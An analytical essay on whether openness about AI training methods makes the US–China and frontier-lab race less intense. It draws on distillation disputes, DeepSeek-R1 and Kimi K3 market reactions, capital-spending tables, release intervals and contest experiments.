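American officials often talk as though the winner of the AI race will take everything. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress recommended acquiring AGI through a programme like the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. President Trump has written "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Yet Rendall and colleagues point out that neither the United States nor China has imposed the secrecy that surrounded nuclear weapons. They also doubt that China is trying to reach superintelligence first, at least judging by its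 public words and actions. They cite the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that people associated with the United States created and spread almost all of the story that China is trying to do so.

The Chinese government's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 aims for wide use of AI, with new AI devices and agents reaching more than 70% penetration by 2027 and 90% by 2030. Abraham and colleagues mention evidence that China may care more about spreading AI through its economy while the United States concentrates on frontier models.

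Chinese companies' open-weight releases are consistent with this view. If the Chinese government thought that the country's best current models could determine who dominates the world, it would probably not let companies give the weights to Americans. But the releases are weak evidence of what it thinks about future models, since developers that are behind have little to lose by sharing and may win users from American products. A better test would be whether the government still let a Chinese laboratory publish after it took the lead.

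The United States also sees some value in openness. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 encourages open-weight models, partly because they could become global standards in business and research. A country gains that advantage through wide use of its models, which requires it to share them.

Since 2022 the United States has used export controls to restrict sales of advanced AI chips to China. Both views of the prize could justify this, because a country needs chips to train a frontier model and to run AI across its economy. But the government later loosened the controls several times and allowed Nvidia to sell its powerful H200 chip to China under certain conditions, which is harder to reconcile with the belief that getting there first is decisive. Rendall and colleagues take this as a sign that Washington hasn't consistently behaved as if it were in a race. The government may also have given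 more weight to Nvidia's sales, or hoped to keep Chinese developers dependent on American hardware.

The dispute over distillation is more directly about methods. On 8 September 2026, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (September 2026). Distillation isn't illegal in itself, though OpenAI and Anthropic restrict it in their terms of use. Chinese officials defended it as a standard technique in talks in July, according to Reuters in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (November 2026).

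An unnamed American official told Reuters that Washington regards distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. The American complaint makes most sense if the government thinks a months-long lead is worth protecting, either because it brings companies revenue or because it might grow. China's reply shows that it wants to keep learning from American models. A country might want that whether it hopes to overtake the leader or only to use AI well at home.

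If the American official is right, stopping distillation would lengthen the American lead. The race would be less close but the prize gap would be larger, so effort could rise or fall. In Stafford and Trager's model, a longer lead could also make a bargain harder to reach, because a leader that feels safe has little reason to offer one. If distillation is only one of several factors, Chinese developers would lose less if it stopped, and the supply of chips would probably matter more.

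## What AI developers did as methods became more and less open

In theory, disclosure can make a race more or less intense, depending on how much it shrinks the prize gap and how close it brings the competitors. AI developers have shared their methods more freely in some years than in others, so we can check whether they raced less hard when they shared more.

### Opening and closing since the 2010s

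In the 2010s, the leading laboratories published much of their important research. Google researchers described the Transformer in 2017. In 2020 OpenAI explained in a long paper how it had trained GPT-3, although it did not release the weights. But in its March 2023 technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI left out the model's size, training data, training method and computing power, and gave both competition and safety as reasons. Its main competitors soon became similarly guarded.

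In July 2024 Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, published an essay in favour of open models, arguing among other things that outside developers would help improve Meta's models. By April 2026 the company was moving away from openness. Epoch AI mentions reports that Meta had discussed dropping its largest open-weight Llama 4 model for a closed one and would keep the weights of its next generation private, though it apparently planned to offer open versions eventually.

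After DeepSeek released the weights of R1 in January 2025, several other Chinese laboratories also released open weights. Baidu gave up its commitment to closed models and cited DeepSeek as a reason. More recently, Alibaba has shown signs of moving back towards closed releases. In July 2026 Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, a model close to the frontier, and promised to publish its weights within days, according to Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*.

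Since 2023 the leading AI developers have become more secretive about their methods, while many of those trailing them have released model weights and parts of their training recipes. There is therefore no single trend in openness to compare with how hard developers are racing. OpenAI stopped sharing details four months after it launched ChatGPT, whose success showed how much a leading model might earn. Spending on AI then rose quickly. Secrecy may have made the race more intense, but the prospect of those earnings could equally have caused both the secrecy and the spending.

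### DeepSeek-R1 as a test

The release of R1 is the closest thing to a test of the argument, because it made a near-frontier model and much of the method behind it public at the same time. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, told investors on a call that DeepSeek's innovations included some of what OpenAI had found in making o1, according to Microsoft's transcript. DeepSeek had therefore disclosed some of the leader's know-how without its consent. If the argument for openness is right, the release should have made a lead in reasoning models less valuable and given developers less reason to hurry.

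R1 was also cheap. DeepSeek put the cost of training the underlying model at $5.6 million, excluding earlier research and experiments. Outside estimates for GPT-4 and Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra were $79 million and $192 million. DeepSeek charged $2.19 per million tokens of output, compared with $60 for the preview of o1. Some analysts doubted DeepSeek's figures, but investors took them seriously. On 27 January 2025 the chipmaker Nvidia lost $589 billion in market value, the largest one-day loss for any company up to then, according to *Nvidia sheds $589 billion in market cap on DeepSeek concerns* (2025).

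Investors usually welcome a new frontier model. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) finds that across 29 releases, including R1, the shares most sensitive to AI news tended to do better than the least sensitive ones. After R1, investors apparently expected developers to buy fewer chips. A developer could do that and still race just as hard, though, if it needed fewer chips for the same model. The share prices of AI developers would be better evidence of how much investors thought leading was worth, but OpenAI and Anthropic had no listed shares.

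*Open-source Generative AI and Firm Value* (Zhao, 2025), a preliminary event study, compared companies' returns with what the wider market's movements would predict. Over the six trading days to 28 January, AI developers and their hardware suppliers lost an average of 4.6%. Companies that had mentioned generative AI in calls with investors during the previous two years, and so were more likely to use it, gained 1.2% relative to those that had not. That is worth about $200 billion across 733 companies. We would expect this pattern if openness moves profits from developers to their customers. However, the 4.6% combines developers with chipmakers, so it could mostly reflect an expected fall in chip sales.

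Kimi K3 offers a useful comparison because it was also close to the frontier but was not especially cheap. Running a standard set of tests on it cost only 29% less than running them on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* gives the changes in share prices around both releases:

| Company or index | R1, January 2025 | Kimi K3, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
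| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| US semiconductor index | −9.1% | −5.8% |
| Alphabet (Google) | −4.2% | −6.5% |
| Meta | +1.9% | −5.2% |
| Microsoft | −2.1% | −0.5% |
| MiniMax | no data | −17.1% |
| Z.ai (listed as Zhipu AI) | no data | −35.1% |

Chipmakers' shares fell most after R1, which was cheap, while those of rival Chinese laboratories fell most after K3, which was expensive. This suggests that Nvidia's shares fell more because of R1's low cost than because of its openness. The fall in Z.ai's shares suggests that a developer with little to sell besides its model can lose much of its value when an equal competitor appears. But Moonshot had not yet released K3's weights, so investors were reacting to a new competitor, and possibly to the promise of free weights. Other news also moved prices that week, including renewed fighting between the United States and Iran.

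### What the large companies did next

Two days after Nvidia's fall, Zuckerberg told investors that heavy spending on infrastructure would be a "strategic advantage over time" (Oreskovic, 2025, *Mark Zuckerberg*). Meta kept its plan to spend $60–65 billion in 2025, up from $39 billion the year before. It also hoped to adopt some of DeepSeek's methods. According to Fortune (2025), Meta had set up four "war rooms" to respond to DeepSeek. Meta was trying to catch up, and a rival's published method seems to have given it a reason to work harder.

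Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, argued that cheaper AI would lead people to use more of it. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, made a similar argument, according to GeekWire. Both companies rent out computing power, so they gain from heavier use of AI no matter who makes the best model, and both needed to reassure nervous shareholders. Microsoft's finance chief expected capital spending to grow more slowly in the financial year starting in July 2025, but CFO Dive reports that spending in the first quarter of that financial year was 74.5% higher than a year earlier.

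OpenAI cut its prices twice within days of R1's release and then released a new reasoning model, o3-mini, on 31 January. The company had announced in December that o3-mini would come out around the end of January, so the date is poor evidence that R1 made it hurry, although *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) describes the model as a response to DeepSeek.

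Spending on data centres and equipment kept rising. The table compares the companies' plans shortly after R1 with their plans for 2026, which *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) takes from their latest forecasts.

| Company | Plan for 2025, early 2025 | Plan for 2026, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | over $100 billion | $220 billion |
| Google | $75 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Microsoft | $80 billion (year to June) | $170 billion |
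| Meta | $60–65 billion | $135–145 billion |
| Total | about $320 billion | $720–740 billion |

The four companies' total for 2026 is nearly three times what they spent in 2024, according to *AI spending surge puts tech giants' cash flow under scrutiny* (Chang, 2026). By comparison, Advisor Perspectives (2026) reported that 21 large American companies, including Exxon Mobil, Walmart and the biggest carmakers, railways and defence contractors, expected to spend $180 billion between them.

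Much of the spending in 2025 probably followed from decisions made before R1, because large data centres take years to plan and build. The spending plans for 2026 are better evidence because the companies made them a year after R1. They then raised those plans from about $640 billion in January to more than $720 billion in October.

Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) also finds no sign of a lasting slowdown. The largest cloud companies' capital spending had quadrupled since the release of GPT-4, growing about 59% a year. In the first quarter of 2026 they spent $156.1 billion, less than 1% above Epoch AI's February projection. However, Epoch AI made that projection a year after R1's release, so we can't infer from its accuracy how much the companies would have spent if DeepSeek had kept its method secret.

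Capital spending is also an imperfect measure of race effort. Amazon's figure includes warehouses and shops. Microsoft told investors it had nearly $300 billion of signed contracts to fulfil, and building data centres for customers who have already signed is not necessarily racing. Meta's spending plans are easier to connect with the race. *Meta beats on Q4 revenue* (Goldman, 2026) describes the company as trying to catch up after its models fell behind those of Google, OpenAI and Anthropic in 2025.

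### Why spending could rise even if openness reduced it

The rise in spending is consistent with openness making the race less intense, because AI was becoming more valuable at the same time. Suppose two evenly matched developers compete in a market worth 100, and whichever takes the lead can expect to earn 50 more than the other. In Tullock's contest with a decisiveness of 1, they spend a total of 25. Now suppose the market grows to 300, while openness cuts the leader's margin from 50% of the market to 30%. The leader then earns 90 more than its rival, and the two spend a total of 45. Spending has risen by 80%, but it is 40% lower than the 75 they would have spent under secrecy.

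AI use grew sharply in this period. On OpenRouter, a marketplace for models, it rose from 0.53 trillion tokens a week when R1 came out to 58 trillion in July 2026, about 110 times as much. Use of the leading American laboratories' closed models there grew almost fortyfold. These figures probably overstate the growth of the whole market, because OpenRouter handles only a small part of the world's AI use and has become more popular.

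A method that needs less computing power can also increase the demand for chips. If a new method does each task with a tenth of the computing power, the industry needs half as many chips if people ask for five times as many tasks, but twice as many if they ask for 20 times as many. Economists call such an increase in demand the Jevons paradox. Nvidia's revenue grew from $44 billion in the quarter ending in April 2025 to $82 billion a year later, which is consistent with the paradox, though Nvidia would also have sold more chips if developers had raced harder.

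R1 also increased openness only slightly. Zhao notes that DeepSeek kept its training data private. The method it disclosed resembled one that OpenAI had already been using for months, and the leading American laboratories did not start publishing in return. Developers planning their next models in 2025 therefore had little reason to expect the winner to share its method. The argument depends on that expectation, so R1 is only a weak test of the argument's last step.

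A better test would compare two kinds of AI whose expected revenue grew at the same rate, such as coding agents and video generators. Leading developers in the first field would have to publish their methods promptly, perhaps because a law or a major customer required it, and everyone would expect the requirement to last. Developers in the second could keep their methods secret. If openness makes races less intense, spending on research and training should grow more slowly in the first field after the rule takes effect. The comparison would have to exclude spending on chips that serve customers, because cheaper AI can increase demand for them. Developers rarely publish figures that separate research and training from serving customers, and no frontier lab has had to publish its methods in this way.

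### How often developers release new models

The time between releases is a rough measure of haste, which is another part of race effort. Cloutier and colleagues calculate that frontier models came out every 213 days on average between 2022 and 2024. The average fell to 120 days in the period that began with the o1 preview in September 2024, and it has been 51 days since agents became the main focus in 2025.

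The intervals between model releases shortened while the leaders kept their methods secret and the followers caught up sooner. This fits the idea that close competitors hurry more, but developers could also have released models faster because AI was writing more of their code. The 51-day figure covers both OpenAI and Anthropic, so if it combines their releases, each company might be releasing a model only every 102 days. A laboratory can also shorten the intervals by dividing the same progress into more releases.

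A release date also doesn't show when the work took place. Within days of Kimi K3's announcement, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5, which overtook it on a widely used index. No laboratory can train a frontier model in a few days, so Anthropic must have had Opus 5 largely ready. Some commentators suspect that American laboratories keep finished models in reserve to answer competitors, although no public evidence confirms this. If they do, a rival's open release could lead a laboratory to launch a model sooner without doing more research.

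### What secrecy tells us

Frontier labs would have little commercial reason to hide their methods if rivals could gain nothing from them, so their secrecy suggests that the know-how part of the prize gap is above zero. But it is weak evidence of how large that part is, because hiding a method costs little. If keeping a training recipe secret costs a lab $5 million a year in lost recruits and outside improvements, its secrecy shows only that it values the secret at more than that, which could be trivial next to the value of its chips and customers. Labs may also keep some methods secret for other reasons, such as the safety concerns that OpenAI mentioned in its report on GPT-4.

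Secrecy that annoys customers is better evidence. Developers of reasoning models often hide or summarise the models' reasoning, partly because rivals could train on it. R1 showed its reasoning, and OpenAI came under pressure to do the same. Developers also slow down or block accounts that seem to be collecting answers for distillation, which risks shutting out legitimate customers. Anthropic says that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax used more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect answers from Claude. If so, the rivals also went to considerable trouble to get what the leader was protecting.

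Nvidia's and OpenAI's releases fit the expectation that developers share what does not threaten their main source of profit. Nvidia has released training data and recipes for some of its Nemotron models, along with the weights. It earns its money from chips, so it gains when other companies train more models. OpenAI released open-weight models in August 2025 but kept its most capable ones closed.

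Meta fits the model by Mladenovic and colleagues less well. In the model, laggards have the most reason to open their work, but Meta became more secretive after it fell behind. A company planning to spend up to $145 billion in a year may expect to be back at the front soon, and may not want to give away its methods once it is.

### Experiments with people

Researchers can keep the value of the market constant in an experiment, but not in the real industry. For *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited people online to play as companies in a two-player race and analysed the choices of 338 of them.

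In each round, both players chose between safe and unsafe development. Safe development moved a player forward one step, while unsafe development moved them 1.5 steps and earned them 1.4 units more that round, whatever the other player did. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one. Whoever had gone further won 100 units, but the winner could suffer a setback and lose everything. The probability of a setback rose with the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen unsafe development, up to 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group, for a winner who had always chosen it.

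The researchers had predicted that people would be more careful when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but they found practically no difference. Players' general willingness to take risks did not predict their choices either. The main results come from analyses the researchers had not planned. The clearest is that people copied their opponents. The odds of choosing unsafe development were about 2.3 times as high if the opponent had done so in the previous round.

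The effect of falling behind, which gives the paper its title, is much less certain. After a round in which both players had chosen safe development, each step of lead reduced a player's odds of switching to unsafe development by about a quarter. This result is barely statistically significant, and it loses significance if the analysis leaves out players' first-round choices. Among players who had just chosen unsafe development against a safe opponent, those further ahead had slightly higher odds of choosing it again.

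If the effect is real, openness might calm followers by bringing them level with the leader, but give the leader more reason to hurry. The analysis estimates a steady change in the odds with each step of lead, so it can't show whether people take the most risks when they are exactly level, as some of the patent-race models would suggest. The experiment also can't show whether a smaller prize would make people more careful, because the winner's prize was 100 in every race.

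Other experiments on contests do vary the prize. Fernández Domingos and Han cite several in which people took more risks when the contest was closer to winner-take-all. Dechenaux, Kovenock and Sheremeta (2015) surveyed the wider field in *A survey of experimental research on contests, all-pay auctions and tournaments*. A common finding is that people spend more than theory predicts. Across 30 experiments that Sheremeta reviewed in 2013, the median excess was 72%. In one of his earlier experiments, more than 40% of participants paid to compete for a prize worth nothing.

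Some people evidently value winning for its own sake, which would weaken the effect of openness. In the earlier contest between two equals, cutting the prize gap from 100 to 40 reduced each one's spending by 60%. If each also values winning itself at 30, they compete as if the gap had been cut from 130 to 70, and each one's spending falls from 32.5 to 17.5, a drop of only 46%. Participants in these experiments play for small sums, so the pleasure of winning may matter more to them than to a company with billions at stake. But executives and researchers may also want the prestige of being first, which they would keep even if the winning method were published.
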